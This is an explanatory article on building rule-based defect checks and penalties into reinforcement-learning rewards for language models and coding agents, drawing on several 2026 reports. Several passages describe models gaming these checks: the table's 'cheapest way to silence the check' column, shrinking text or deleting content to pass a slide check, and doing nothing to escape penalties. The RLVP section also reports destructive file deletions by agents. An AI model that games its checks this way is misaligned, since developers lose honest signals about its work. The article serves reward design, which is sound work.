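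Another way to test a check for false alarms is to run it on text that should be clean. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of about 2.5 million worked examples in each of five languages by machine-translating English originals. They ran their filters for bad translations on the English originals too. One filter looked for text mostly in capital letters, which the translation model sometimes produced. It flagged between 0.22% and 5.42% of examples in the translated languages but only 0.005% in English. The filter therefore rarely mistakes ordinary text for the defect, though this test does not measure how many bad translations it misses.

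A check can also be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, so a defect is rule-checkable only if the check's results agree with what people see. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rewards that developers use to train models on code. Some of these rewards score a model's description of a program by counting the word sequences it shares with a reference description. The count is always the same for the same text, but it measures overlap in wording better than it measures correctness.

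### Ten defects sorted

The table applies the procedure to ten defects from chat, reasoning and coding agents. The last column would change for some products; a translation service, for instance, would need a different language rule.

| Defect | Simplest check | Legitimate exception | Cheapest way to silence the check | Assign to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | Identify the language of the prose | Translation requests, quotations | Replace prose with formulas or code | Rule |
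| Condescension | Search for words such as "obviously" | Experts talking to each other | Drop the words and keep the tone | Judgement |
| Padding | Limit the number of words | A request for a long essay | Cut useful detail and keep the filler | Both |
| Looping text | Count repeated word sequences | Refrains, tables, code | Change a word in each copy | Rule |
| Reasoning outside its tags | Parse the tags | A question about the tags themselves | Leave the tagged part empty | Rule |
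| Answer that does not follow from the reasoning | Compare the last result with the answer | A late correction | State the answer without deriving it | Judgement |
| Invalid tool call | Compare the call with the tool's specification | Faults in the test environment | Make fewer calls | Rule |
| Pointless repetition of a tool call | Look for identical calls in a row | Waiting for a slow build to finish | Change an argument that has no effect | Both |
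| Temporary files left behind | Compare the folder before and after | Files the user asked for | Write them somewhere else | Rule |
| Fix not properly tested | Look for a test command after the last edit | No relevant tests exist | Run a trivial test | Judgement |

The fourth column is often the deciding factor. A model that evades the language check by writing formulas instead of sentences will usually lose correctness or clarity, which other rewards can detect. But a model can avoid the word "obviously" without losing anything and still insult the student, so the word list could be accurate on today's outputs and useless after a few hundred training steps.

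A developer needs to divide a mixed defect before assigning its parts to training penalties or preference alignment. Suppose an agent makes a presentation in which one slide has an ugly layout and text running off the bottom. A program can check every slide for overflowing text using the positions that the presentation software reports. If the slide is 540 points high and the text box starts 120 points from the top and contains 14 lines of 36 points each, the text ends at 624 points, 84 below the edge. The agent could pass this check by shrinking the text to an unreadable size, so the developer adds a minimum font size. The agent could then delete half the content, and a geometric rule can't determine whether the missing half mattered.

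The ugly layout can't be measured this way. A program can count colours or compare margins, but many attractive slides break whatever limits it sets. A judge that sees an image of the finished slide, or people comparing two versions, can assess the layout and the missing content together. The rule still helps because the preference stage no longer has to use comparisons on unreadable slides.

### How the common checks work

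Language identification usually relies on a small statistical classifier. A widely used one, fastText, breaks words into short runs of letters, looks up a learned list of numbers for each run, averages the lists and turns the result into a probability for each language. Code, formulas and web addresses look much the same in every language, so the program removes them before running the classifier. It then compares the most probable language of the remaining prose with the language the answer should be in. A single score for the whole answer can miss one Chinese paragraph in a long English text, so a careful check also scores each paragraph. The classifier is itself a trained model and makes mistakes that a bracket counter can't, especially on short passages. But it stays fixed while the policy trains, so the same text always gets the same score.

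Repetition is usually measured in *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The twelve words "we check the sum we check the sum we check the sum" contain nine four-word windows but only four different sequences, so five of the nine windows, or 56%, repeat an earlier one. This measure also counts a phrase that returns pages later. A loop detector counts only copies that directly follow one another, which suits cases where a model has got stuck. A third measure is how much the text shrinks when compressed. Compression programs replace repeated stretches with short references, so looping text shrinks far more than ordinary text.

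Format checks work better when they parse the text instead of counting symbols. Counting dollar signs would catch the unclosed formula in the student's answer, but it would also flag "the ticket costs $5". Counting brackets would pass a text with the closing bracket before the opening one. A parser reads from left to right, adds each opening mark to a list and removes it when it reaches the matching closing mark. It reports an error if a closing mark has no partner or if anything remains on the list at the end. It doesn't assess the quality of the text between the marks.

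Length is the easiest property to measure, but a limit can do damage. In one of their comparison runs, Wang and Xiong subtracted this amount from the reward:

½ · (length / 300) − ½

The length term is zero for a response at the target length of 300. It subtracts 0.5 from the reward for a response twice as long and adds 0.25 for one half as long, and the bonus keeps growing as the response shrinks. Only the reward model's score, which also counted towards the reward, discouraged very short answers. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the model trained this way scored 7.29, compared with 7.68 without the length term. A permitted range with both a lower and an upper limit, like the one Microsoft AI uses, doesn't reward ever shorter answers.

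To validate a tool call, a program parses it, looks up the tool's name, and checks that every required argument is present and has the right type. The program also checks where the call appears. KAT-Coder-V2.5, for example, penalises calls that the model writes inside its reasoning, where the surrounding software will not execute them. Finally, the tool runs and the program looks for an error message. This catches calls that are well formed but wrong, such as a request to replace a line that doesn't exist in the file.

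An error message doesn't always mean the model made a mistake. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* says that about 16% of the early rollouts audited contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. The developers repaired the sandbox and brought its error rate below 2%. Before the repair, a penalty for failed calls would have punished the model for full disks and wrongly set system variables. A failing test is not a tool-call defect either, since an agent that runs a test to reproduce a bug expects it to fail.

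### ReasonXL's checks in detail

Gurgurov and colleagues used rules first to clean their corpus and then to train models to reason in German, French, Italian or Spanish. They checked for similar defects both times but handled them differently.

The corpus's language filter runs fastText on the prose only. It scores the prompt, the reasoning, the final answer and the whole response separately, because the most common failure was a translated prompt followed by reasoning still in English. It ignores classifications with a confidence below 0.60, or below 0.70 for single paragraphs, and treats an example as partly untranslated if fastText confidently identifies at least 25% of its paragraphs as being in another language. It removes such an example only if the prompt is in the target language and doesn't ask for a different one. Without the exception for prompts that ask for another language,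 it would have deleted every translation exercise in the corpus. The filter finds these requests by searching for verbs such as "translate" and for names of languages and nationalities.

Its repetition filter removes an example if it contains 30 identical tokens in a row or 15 consecutive copies of a sequence of two to five tokens. It also removes texts of at least 200 tokens that compress to less than about an eighteenth of their size. Other filters check for garbled characters, unclosed code blocks and final answers that differ from the English original. The final-answer filter catches a translated "nein" where the answer key has "no", which someone reading only the German text would not notice.

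The simplest check is only a start. The translation model sometimes copied its own instructions into the output, and searching for fixed phrases from those instructions missed many cases because they appeared in the target language with varying wording. The researchers instead searched for a numbered list of at least six items that contained both a reference to the LaTeX typesetting system and a verb for translating. On 200,000 German examples, this found everything the phrase search had found and 30.4% more. It found no cases in the English originals, where the fault could not occur.

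For reinforcement learning, Gurgurov and colleagues turned four checks into one reward.

| Component | What the program computes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if the boxed answer matches the key, otherwise 0 | 1.0 |
| Language | fastText's score for the target language: 60% from the reasoning, 40% from the rest | 0.2 |
| Format | 0.1 for opening the reasoning block, 0.3 for closing it, 0.1 for a boxed answer, 0.5 if the reasoning ends before the box | 0.1 |
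| Repetition | Between 0 and −1 for loops, overused tokens and runs of one character | 0.3 |

With these weights, a correct answer earns at least 0.7 however badly the model presents it, and a wrong one earns at most 0.3. The language reward has and needs no exception for translation requests, since all 20,000 training prompts for each language are mathematics problems translated into that language. A developer who reused the reward on general chat would have to add one. The format reward gives its full score to an empty reasoning block followed by a boxed answer, so only the accuracy reward gives the model a reason to put anything in the block.

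The repetition reward is much stricter than the corpus filter. It counts consecutive copies of sequences of one to five tokens, starting with the longest so that it doesn't count the same loop twice. It also counts any token that makes up more than 15% of the text, and any run of four or more identical characters. Read literally, the last rule would count the zeros in 10000, which could be a valid answer to a mathematics problem. A short text can also easily break the 15% rule, since two uses of "the" in a twelve-word sentence make up 16.7% of it. These false alarms do less harm here than in a filter, because each one deducts a fraction of a point instead of removing the whole example.

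The program divides the total by the square root of the number of tokens and caps the result at 1. If the raw total is 20, a text of 400 tokens gets the full penalty of 1, while a text of 6,400 tokens gets 0.25. A few accidental repeats therefore matter little in a long answer. But if the whole text loops, the raw total grows with the text's length, and the penalty soon reaches the cap.

The researchers started from two small models that reasoned only in English. They fine-tuned each on the translated corpus and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over six benchmarks in the target language.

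| Language | SmolLM3-3B: original | Fine-tuned | After RL | OpenThinker3-7B: original | Fine-tuned | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 59.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 |
| Italian | 64.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| French | 64.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 45.4 | 58.7 |

After fine-tuning, between 72.5% and 96.5% of the reasoning was in the target language, and reinforcement learning raised this to 100% in all eight cases. Accuracy recovered fully in German and Italian but only partly in Spanish and French.

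These results show that the checks can work alongside a task reward, but not how much each check contributed, because the researchers trained no version without the language or repetition term. They also measured the language of the reasoning with fastText, the same tool that supplied the reward, so the 100% would include any text that fastText misclassifies as the target language. The final models also received a system prompt in the target language during evaluation, while the original and fine-tuned models had none, which may account for some of the improvement.

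### When a rule describes a pattern of behaviour

Rules become less reliable when the defect lies in a sequence of actions. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, studied this in agents that fix bugs in Python, C++ and Java. Their software, ToolPulse, monitors an agent and sends it a reminder when it detects a symptom of poor tool use. It doesn't train the agent, but a developer might turn rules like its triggers into penalties. The table covers 1,080 runs with reminders.

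| Symptom | Rule | Triggers | Valid triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated call | Three identical calls in a row | 164 | All, by definition |
| Blind edit | Editing a file before viewing it | 86 | All, by definition |
| Repeated failure | The same error twice within a short span, with no change to the program or environment in between | 154 | 110 |
| Cycle | The same series of action types three times in a row | 48 | 29 |
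| Fixation | Three consecutive stretches of work with similar measurements | 1,841 | 1,134 |

For the last three symptoms, a language model classified each trigger as valid or invalid based on the steps around it. It rejected 700 of the 1,841 fixation triggers (38%) and left seven undecided. The true number of false alarms is probably higher, because an expert who checked 100 of the model's verdicts on these symptoms changed 13, all to "invalid".

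The fixation rule describes each step by numbers such as the length of the agent's reasoning, the tool and arguments it used, the length of the output and the running time. It then compares stretches of three, five or eight steps. The rule measures similarity, but the defect is a lack of progress. A stuck agent produces similar numbers again and again, but so does one that is sensibly reading ten related files.

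The 38% also depends on how the researchers ran the experiment. One of the four kinds of reminder they tried, advice written by a second language model, accounts for 1,124 of the fixation triggers. In those runs the rule often fired on consecutive steps, up to 30 in a row. In the other runs, 502 of the 717 triggers (70%) were valid, compared with 56% in the runs with written advice. Even at 70%, the rule would make a poor training penalty. Fixation triggers appeared in 570 of the 1,080 runs, so more than half of all runs would lose reward, many of them because of invalid triggers.

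The first two rows of the table look perfect only because Yang and colleagues defined the symptom as whatever the rule catches. Three identical calls in a row may be a reasonable way to wait for a build. The researchers did test the threshold in a pilot study, where they flagged two identical calls. One of the models repeated a call three times in that study, and each time it moved on to a different action without intervention. They raised the limit to three so that agents could correct themselves.

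The researchers did not write an online rule for a sixth symptom, needlessly broad exploration, because a search that returns thousands of lines may be necessary in an unfamiliar codebase. Instead, a rule picked out searches whose output or running time was in the top 5%, and a language model assessed those in context after the run. It confirmed 799 of 3,191 candidates. To look for misses, the researchers also gave it 1,470 searches that fell just short of the limits, and it found the symptom in 129 (8.8%). An expert who reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts on this symptom accepted all 20 positive ones but overturned 10 of the 80 negative ones. Detecting this symptom therefore took both a rule, to reduce the number of searches the model had to read, and the model's judgement, to decide which were needlessly broad.

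### KAT-Coder-V2.5's division of labour

KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers faced similar defects during training and split them between rule penalties and a judge. Besides the defects covered so far, the rules also penalise repeated use of the same tool within a turn, too many simultaneous calls, and temporary scripts or logs left behind after the task. The penalties apply whether or not the agent solves the task.

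The judge handles faults that depend on the circumstances, such as changing code without reproducing the bug or running too few tests afterwards. The developers built its rubric by reading failed runs and collecting recurrent mistakes. Each criterion has conditions. For example, failing to run the existing tests counts against the agent only if relevant tests exist. The rubric has a separate entry for an agent that never reproduces the bug but correctly identifies its cause by reading the code. A rule requiring a test run before the first edit would penalise that agent, and the developers wanted to avoid this sort of unfair penalty.

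Some items on the judge's list don't need a judge, because a rule could check them. One is squeezing a long Python program into a single command line, which a program could detect fairly well by counting characters. Another is repeatedly using wrong test commands, many of which leave recognisable error messages. It may still be convenient to keep these items in the same rubric as related faults.

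The developers found that an untrained model did not apply the rubric strictly, so they trained one by reinforcement learning on runs that people had annotated. Let H be the set of criteria that the annotators marked as violated and J the set that the judge reports. When H is not empty, the judge's reward is

|H ∩ J| / |H| − λ · |J \ H|

The first term is the share of real violations that the judge finds. The second subtracts λ for each violation it reports wrongly. If people marked four violations and the judge finds three of them but also reports a false one, its reward is 0.75 − λ. For a run without violations, the first term is 1, so the judge does best by reporting nothing. The developers kept only annotations with clear evidence. They say that errors from superficial keyword matching fell after training. The division is reasoned, but nobody outside the company can measure its benefit,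 because the developers publish no error rates for the judge and no comparison with a model trained on rules alone.

### Written rules that a model applies

Some developers write explicit rules and let a language model decide whether an output satisfies them. DeepMind did something similar in 2022 with Sparrow, a dialogue system. It wrote rules for the system's behaviour, asked people to label violations and trained a model on the labels. In 2024, OpenAI introduced what it called rule-based rewards for safety training. As Wang and Xiong describe the method, it breaks a policy into simple propositions about a response and uses them as inputs to a fitted linear model. Such a reward has the form

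R = w_1 · p_1 + w_2 · p_2 + … + w_k · p_k

where p_i is the probability, according to a grader model, that proposition i is true, and w_i is a fitted weight. A proposition might be that the response refuses the request, or that it lectures the user. The sum is ordinary arithmetic, but the probabilities come from a language model that reads the response. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, therefore count the method among those whose key decision remains opaque and hard to verify.

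Wang and Xiong's own method, AUTORULE, derives its rules from preference data instead. They used 256 comparisons from one dataset, and merging similar rules reduced the list to 1–2% of its original size. One surviving rule, which no program could check, begins "Balance thoroughness with brevity to prevent information overload". The extra reward is the share of rules that a small language model marks as satisfied.

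That model's answers varied between repeated tries at a sampling temperature of 1. Training used a temperature of 0, so the model always chooses its most probable answer. This makes the verdicts nearly repeatable but no better justified. A response that would have passed a rule 55 times out of 100 now passes every time, and a slight change of wording could make it fail every time.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, the model trained with AUTORULE beat GPT-4's answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the best alternative. But the researchers told the small model to answer yes only if the response satisfied the rule and was also concise, so every rule included an implicit length limit. In two further runs, they removed the conciseness instruction, the scaling of the rule reward or both, and the win rate fell to 14.5% and 16.5%, below the best alternative. Some of the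 improvement may therefore come from brevity, which a program can measure.

Lyu and Rahmani's method separates the two parts of a rule-based reward so that each can be tested separately. First, a language model fills in a form about each prompt and response, with entries such as the topic, whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turn the form into a verdict, and the verdicts decide which of two responses to prefer. This second part is deterministic, so anyone can recompute a preference from the stored entries. A program confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same form.

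The entries themselves were less dependable. The researchers compared the model's answers about 200 prompts with the most common answer among six people. On whether a prompt requested step-by-step instructions, the model marked yes 43 times when the most common human answer was no, and it never made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy on that entry was 76%, but it made no errors in recognising fictional stories. For eight prompts, it replied with a refusal or a supportive message instead of filling in the form. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, where a safety reward most depends on correct entries.

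A single wrong entry on the form can reverse the outcome. Suppose a history student asks why a particular poison was common in the nineteenth century. If the model correctly records a historical question that asks for no instructions, the rules rate a substantive answer as helpful and a refusal as unjustified. If it wrongly records a request for instructions, they rate the answer as harmful and the refusal as justified, and rerunning them on that form will always give the same result.

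Lyu and Rahmani also gave the same eight rules to the same language model as plain sentences and asked it for verdicts directly. Both methods produced a preference on 443 pairs of responses. The preferences matched on 350 pairs and were opposite on the other 93, or 21%. Lyu and Rahmani treat neither set of preferences as correct, but a developer who used one in place of the other would have trained the policy in the opposite direction on a fifth of the pairs.

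## Turning checks into rewards and combining them with the task reward

Once a check works, the developer has to decide how large the penalty for a defect should be and whether to apply it when the answer is wrong. In the formulas below, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is 1 if the check finds the defect and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
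| Weighted sum | R = c − λ·d |
| Gate | R = c − λ·d if c = 1, otherwise R = 0 |
| Product | R = c · (1 − λ·d) |
| Lexicographic order | R = c, or R = −d if c is the same for every rollout in the group |
| Separate normalisation | A = z(c) + w·z(−d), where z subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and w is a weight |

A *gate* is a condition that must hold before another reward term counts. Here, the penalty applies only if the answer is correct. Lexicographic order works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. The gate and the product give identical rewards when c can only be 1 or 0. When the task reward is a graded score, they differ because the gate needs a threshold, while the product removes a fixed share of the score.

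### One group under four rules

Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, one correct rollout and one wrong rollout contain the defect, and the penalty is 0.2. The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages, with w = 1 in the last column.

| Rollout | Sum | Gate | Lexicographic | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, flawed | +0.78 | +0.77 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct, clean | +1.18 | +1.21 | +1 | +2 |
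| Wrong, clean | −0.78 | −0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, flawed | −1.18 | −0.99 | −1 | −2 |

The sum ranks the rollouts as most developers would. It also separates the two wrong answers, so the model can learn to avoid the defect even when it fails the task. But when every answer is wrong, training makes the wrong answers without the defect more likely. The gate avoids this because all wrong answers earn 0, so an all-wrong group produces no update. However, if a model solves only 5% of its problems, and the defect is equally common in right and wrong answers, a gated penalty doesn't apply to 95% of the flawed outputs.

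Under lexicographic order, the defect has no effect in this group because its answers differ in correctness. The defect counts only in groups where all answers tie on correctness, and there the size of the penalty makes no difference. Normalising the two rewards separately and weighting them equally makes cleanliness as important as correctness, so the correct but flawed answer and the wrong but clean one both contribute nothing to the update.

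The size of the penalty matters most in the sum. With a penalty of 1.2, the flawed correct answer earns −0.2, the clean correct answer 1, the clean wrong answer 0 and the flawed wrong answer −1.2. Their advantages are −0.13, +1.41, +0.13 and −1.41, so training now makes the flawed correct answer less likely and the clean wrong answer more likely. The gate doesn't help, because the flawed correct answer still earns −0.2 and the wrong ones earn 0. Several small penalties can have the same effect, since six penalties of 0.2 also add up to 1.2. A developer should therefore compare the largest possible total of the extra terms with the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer.

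Microsoft AI uses one weighted sum throughout its specialised training runs, and its usual settings pass this test:

R = R_task + 0.5 · R_lang − 0.25 · R_len

R_lang starts at 1 and falls by 0.005 for each non-English word in the reasoning, to a minimum of 0. Each such word lowers the total reward by 0.0025, up to a maximum of 0.5. R_len is the problem's pass rate (the share of rollouts that solve it) times the response's length as a fraction of the maximum. The laboratory keeps only problems with pass rates between 10% and 80%, so length lowers the total reward by at most 0.2. If the task reward is 1 or 0, a correct answer receives at least 0.8 and a wrong one less than 0.5. The pass-rate filter also removes groups in which every rollout has the same task reward, where the language and length terms alone would determine the update.

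Microsoft AI added the language term mainly to keep training stable, not to help readers. Mixed-language reasoning coincided with spikes in the mismatch between the probabilities that its text-generation and training software computed, and this mismatch eventually destabilised training. The laboratory found that top-p sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens when the model writes, prevented isolated foreign words about as well as the language term did, so a developer can sometimes remove a defect without a penalty.

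### Should a penalty change the optimum?

Even a small penalty subtracted from the task reward can lower accuracy. Training maximises the average reward, which is the probability of a correct answer minus the penalty size λ times the probability of the defect. Suppose a model can eliminate a defect that appears in 30% of its outputs, but only by lowering its accuracy by 5 percentage points. If λ is 0.2, removing the defect adds 0.06 to the average reward and the lost accuracy subtracts 0.05, so training favours the change. If λ is 0.1, removing the defect adds only 0.03, so training favours keeping it. DeepSeek accepted a similar trade-off when it kept its language reward despite slightly lower coding results.

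In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a class of extra rewards that can't cause such a trade. Assign a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to every state s. Whenever an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, add the reward

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Their theorem states that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the choice of Φ. They also proved a converse: for any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some environment in which adding it makes the wrong policy optimal.

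The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. When the extra rewards along a rollout are added together, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). All rollouts for a prompt start in the same state, and the potential at the end of every rollout is zero by convention, so they all receive the same total. Such rewards can still speed up learning by indicating earlier which actions help. But if a developer adds only their total to a rollout's score, it has no effect because GRPO subtracts it with the group's mean.

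A defect penalty, by contrast, is meant to change which behaviour is optimal. Under the task reward alone, a model that always solves the problem and always repeats a paragraph is already optimal. An extra reward with the theorem's guarantee would leave that model optimal, and so would be useless against the repetition. *RLVP* makes the related point that the theorem certifies which signals are safe but gives little guidance on which are useful. The developer wants to change which correct answers are best without making any wrong answer better than a correct one, and a small penalty does this only approximately, as the example above shows.

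### Gates for safety and style

A developer can also reverse the gate, so that an output with a serious defect gets no reward for its other qualities. Microsoft AI does this for safety. If a judge finds that a response violates the lab's policy, the response receives the minimum reward regardless of its other scores.

An audit of sampled responses supports this choice. The reward model, trained on human ratings from 1 to 5, gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the responses that violated the policy. In a weighted average, a pleasant style could therefore partly offset forbidden content. Graded safety scores were also not a good substitute for the yes-or-no verdict, since their correlation with it was only 0.29.

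A false alarm does more harm with this kind of gate than with a small penalty. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, neither has a defect, and a detector wrongly flags one of them. With a penalty of 0.2, that rollout's advantage is still +0.77. If the flag reduces its reward to 0, the advantage becomes −0.58, and training pushes the model away from a good answer. A reversed gate therefore suits a very accurate check, or a defect so serious, such as a safety violation, that losing some good outputs is acceptable. It does not suit a check for stray dollar signs, which is less accurate and targets a minor defect.

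For another set of prompts, which train the model to follow instructions, Microsoft AI uses lexicographic order, so it doesn't have to weight obedience against quality. It first scores whether the response obeys the user's constraints, and counts general quality only if all the rollouts in the group tie on that. The developers chose this method because their rewards have different scales and some prompts produce a wider range of scores than others.

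The drawback of this rule is that large groups seldom tie. Microsoft AI typically samples 128 rollouts per problem. If a model satisfies a yes-or-no constraint 90% of the time, all 128 rollouts satisfy it in about one in 700,000 groups, compared with about one in five for groups of 16. If the model satisfies it 99% of the time, all 128 do so in 28% of groups. Microsoft AI also averages several judgements of each constraint, which makes exact ties even rarer. A developer who relies on this rule should log how often the lower terms affect the reward.

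*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a softer gate used to train LongCat-Flash, a model built by the Chinese company Meituan. If a response's rubric score is below 0.5, its reward model score is capped at the rubric score. A response with 0.3 on the rubric and 0.9 from the reward model therefore gets 0.3 for both. A similar rule limits the reward for brevity when the main task score is low. A small grading error near the threshold still has a large effect. If the reward model gives 0.9, raising the rubric score from 0.49 to 0.50 raises the reward model score after capping from 0.49 to 0.9.

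A rule can also gate a learned judgement of style. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DOCREWARD*, trained a reward model on 117,000 pairs of documents with the same text but different structure and formatting. They then used it to train models that write code to produce formatted Word documents. The total reward was

R = R_rule + α · I · σ(R_style)

R_rule is 0 if the code fails and otherwise measures how much of the original text the document preserves. I is 1 if R_rule exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, σ maps the style score to the range from 0 to 1, and α is the weight on that score. If the threshold is high enough, a well-styled document that is missing half its text receives no style reward.

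| Model and reward | Documents produced successfully (%) | Text overlap with original | Average human rank among the six (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, no further training | 30 | 20.6 | 4.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, rule only | 98 | 97.9 | 4.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, rule and style | 100 | 98.0 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o, original | 52 | 48.7 | 3.18 |
| GPT-4o, rule only | 66 | 62.2 | 2.70 |
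| GPT-4o, rule and style | 78 | 74.3 | 2.02 |

For GPT-4o, the researchers used a variant of GRPO that doesn't change the model's parameters. The rule fixed most of Qwen's broken documents but barely improved their rank. Adding the style score improved the rank without harming the text. This counts against a strict reading of the principle, because a judgement about layout worked in the same stage as the rule. The evidence for the gate is weaker, because the comparison doesn't include a version with the style score but no gate.

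### Length costs that depend on the task

Penalising length requires more care than penalising the other defects because a long answer may be justified. Microsoft AI multiplies its length penalty by the pass rate, so the penalty for the same extra words is eight times as large on a problem the model solves 80% of the time as on one it solves 10% of the time. It removes the penalty in the final stage, when responses may reach about 128,000 tokens. In its helpfulness and safety run, the acceptable length range also varies by prompt.

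Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent, describes a cost that rises more slowly as the agent does more work:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted mix of the tokens the agent writes and reads, its tool calls and its turns, while k and q set the curvature. With the illustrative values k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of work add 2 to the penalty, and so do the 9 units from 15 to 24. An unnecessary search therefore adds more to the penalty in a two-minute fix than in a long redesign. According to the developers, the agent learned efficient habits under this penalty, such as making several tool calls in parallel.

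The most detailed comparison is in the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that uses a shopper's recent clicks and purchases to predict their next search. The model writes its reasoning and then one search query. The quality score for this output combines agreement with the shopper's actual query, support from the shopper's behaviour, and an assessment by a frozen language model that is not given the length of the reasoning. Fixed checks override this score if, for example, the output contains no readable query.

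The developers trained six versions from the same starting model. The first used only the quality reward, and the second added a plain length penalty. The other four introduced these changes one after another:

- The length penalty applies only to outputs that pass the hard checks and a quality threshold, and only to reasoning above a fixed budget.
- Each prompt gets its own budget B, based on the shorter lengths among the good outputs in its group.
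- The weight λ of the length cost rises when good outputs exceed their budgets by more than a target amount, and falls when they exceed them by less.
- The length cost multiplies quality instead of being subtracted from it, and a further check stops a clearly worse output from overtaking a better one.

With reasoning length L and quality Q, the last version gives a good output the reward

Q · exp(−λ · max(0, L − B) / B)

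subject to a minimum. If the budget is 20 tokens and λ is 0.2, a good output with a quality of 0.80 and 30 tokens of reasoning earns 0.72. Reasoning shorter than 20 tokens earns no bonus, so there is no reward for deleting evidence once an output is within budget.

| Version | Quality (%) | Outputs above the quality threshold (%) | Hard failures (%) | Outputs with written reasoning (%) | Median reasoning length (tokens) |
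|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.5 | 48.0 | 8.5 | 92.0 | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2 | 64.5 | 3.6 | 97.0 | 62 |
| Plain length penalty | 64.8 | 42.1 | 10.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gate and fixed budget | 74.0 | 67.5 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 42 |
| Budget for each prompt | 75.2 | 69.0 | 2.7 | 97.0 | 24 |
| Adaptive weight | 75.7 | 70.0 | 2.6 | 97.6 | 20 |
| Product and ranking check | 78.6 | 74.0 | 1.6 | 98.5 | 14 |

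With the plain penalty, quality reached 72.8% early in training, with a median of only 6 tokens of reasoning. With more training, written reasoning all but disappeared and quality fell below that of the starting model. The judge still gave the queries 0.81 out of 1 for expression, but their score for fitting the shopper's behaviour fell from 0.63 before training to 0.39. A developer who stopped early, or who measured only fluency and length, would have concluded that the penalty worked.

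The gated versions kept the reasoning and shortened it. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the developers introduced the gate and the fixed budget together, and either may have prevented the collapse. The last step has the same problem, because it combined the product with the ranking check. The developers keep their exact training settings internal, so outsiders can't tell whether a smaller plain penalty would have worked. The judge behind the reward also contributes to the evaluation, so some of the final model's lead may come from a better fit to that judge. The plain version's collapse is less likely to be an effect of the judge, since it shows in the reasoning length and the fixed checks as well as in the judge's scores.

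### Penalising actions without teaching inaction

To keep agents from escaping penalties by doing nothing, *RLVP* combines penalties for specific bad actions with a few demonstrations and credits for the correct actions, such as reading a file before overwriting it. It also requires that the task reward remain the main reason to act, so a developer should never train on a penalty alone, and that agents be unable to earn a credit or escape a penalty by a trick.

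The method applies the penalty to the tokens of the offending action instead of lowering the score of the whole rollout. It normalises these action scores separately from the task reward before combining the two. In one experiment with four-stage file tasks, the model needed twice as many episodes to reach the target success rate when the researchers combined the action scores into a single total.

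The clearest evidence against training on a penalty alone comes from theorem proving. A 30-billion-parameter model received a penalty for every proof step that the checking software rejected, and no other reward. Success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid the penalty by attempting nothing. With an added credit for steps that advanced the proof, two runs still collapsed and the third reached 100%. All the versions without a penalty kept working. Rejected steps are a normal part of searching for a proof, so they make a poor target for a penalty even when a program can detect them perfectly.

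Penalties worked better against actions that the task didn't need. On a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the task reward alone made 3.71 harmful moves per episode, such as deleting files destructively. With the full method, it made 0.66. Its productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, so it hadn't become passive. Success rates were 12.2% without the penalties and 9.7% with them, a difference well within the variation between the five runs. With so few successes, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the penalties would hurt a capable agent's performance.

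In other tests, the penalty did not reliably produce behaviour that was both clean and successful without the credit and a few scripted demonstrations. The demonstrations matter most when the model never finds the correct action by itself. In one task, writing to a protected file silently did nothing unless the agent had first read an access file and requested permission. Every method that used only rewards ended with no successes, while adding a single demonstration led to success on all new examples.

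*RLVP* also gives a reason not to gate every penalty on success. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software bugs that it almost never fixed. Its behaviour did not change when the task reward was the only signal. Adding credits and penalties for its actions led it to run more tests and make fewer untested edits, although it still fixed nothing. The increase in tests is unsurprising because the credits rewarded test runs, but the drop in untested edits shows that a model can learn to avoid a defect from failed attempts alone.

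The researchers also replaced the rule with the model itself as judge, used only to give penalties. The judge found every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct. Yet violations stayed at 0.94 per episode, compared with 0.38 under the rule, and the model never completed the task. The researchers blame the judge's false alarms and describe the rule as decisive in every run. But success with the rule averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. Three runs with such varied results are weak evidence for a general claim about judges.

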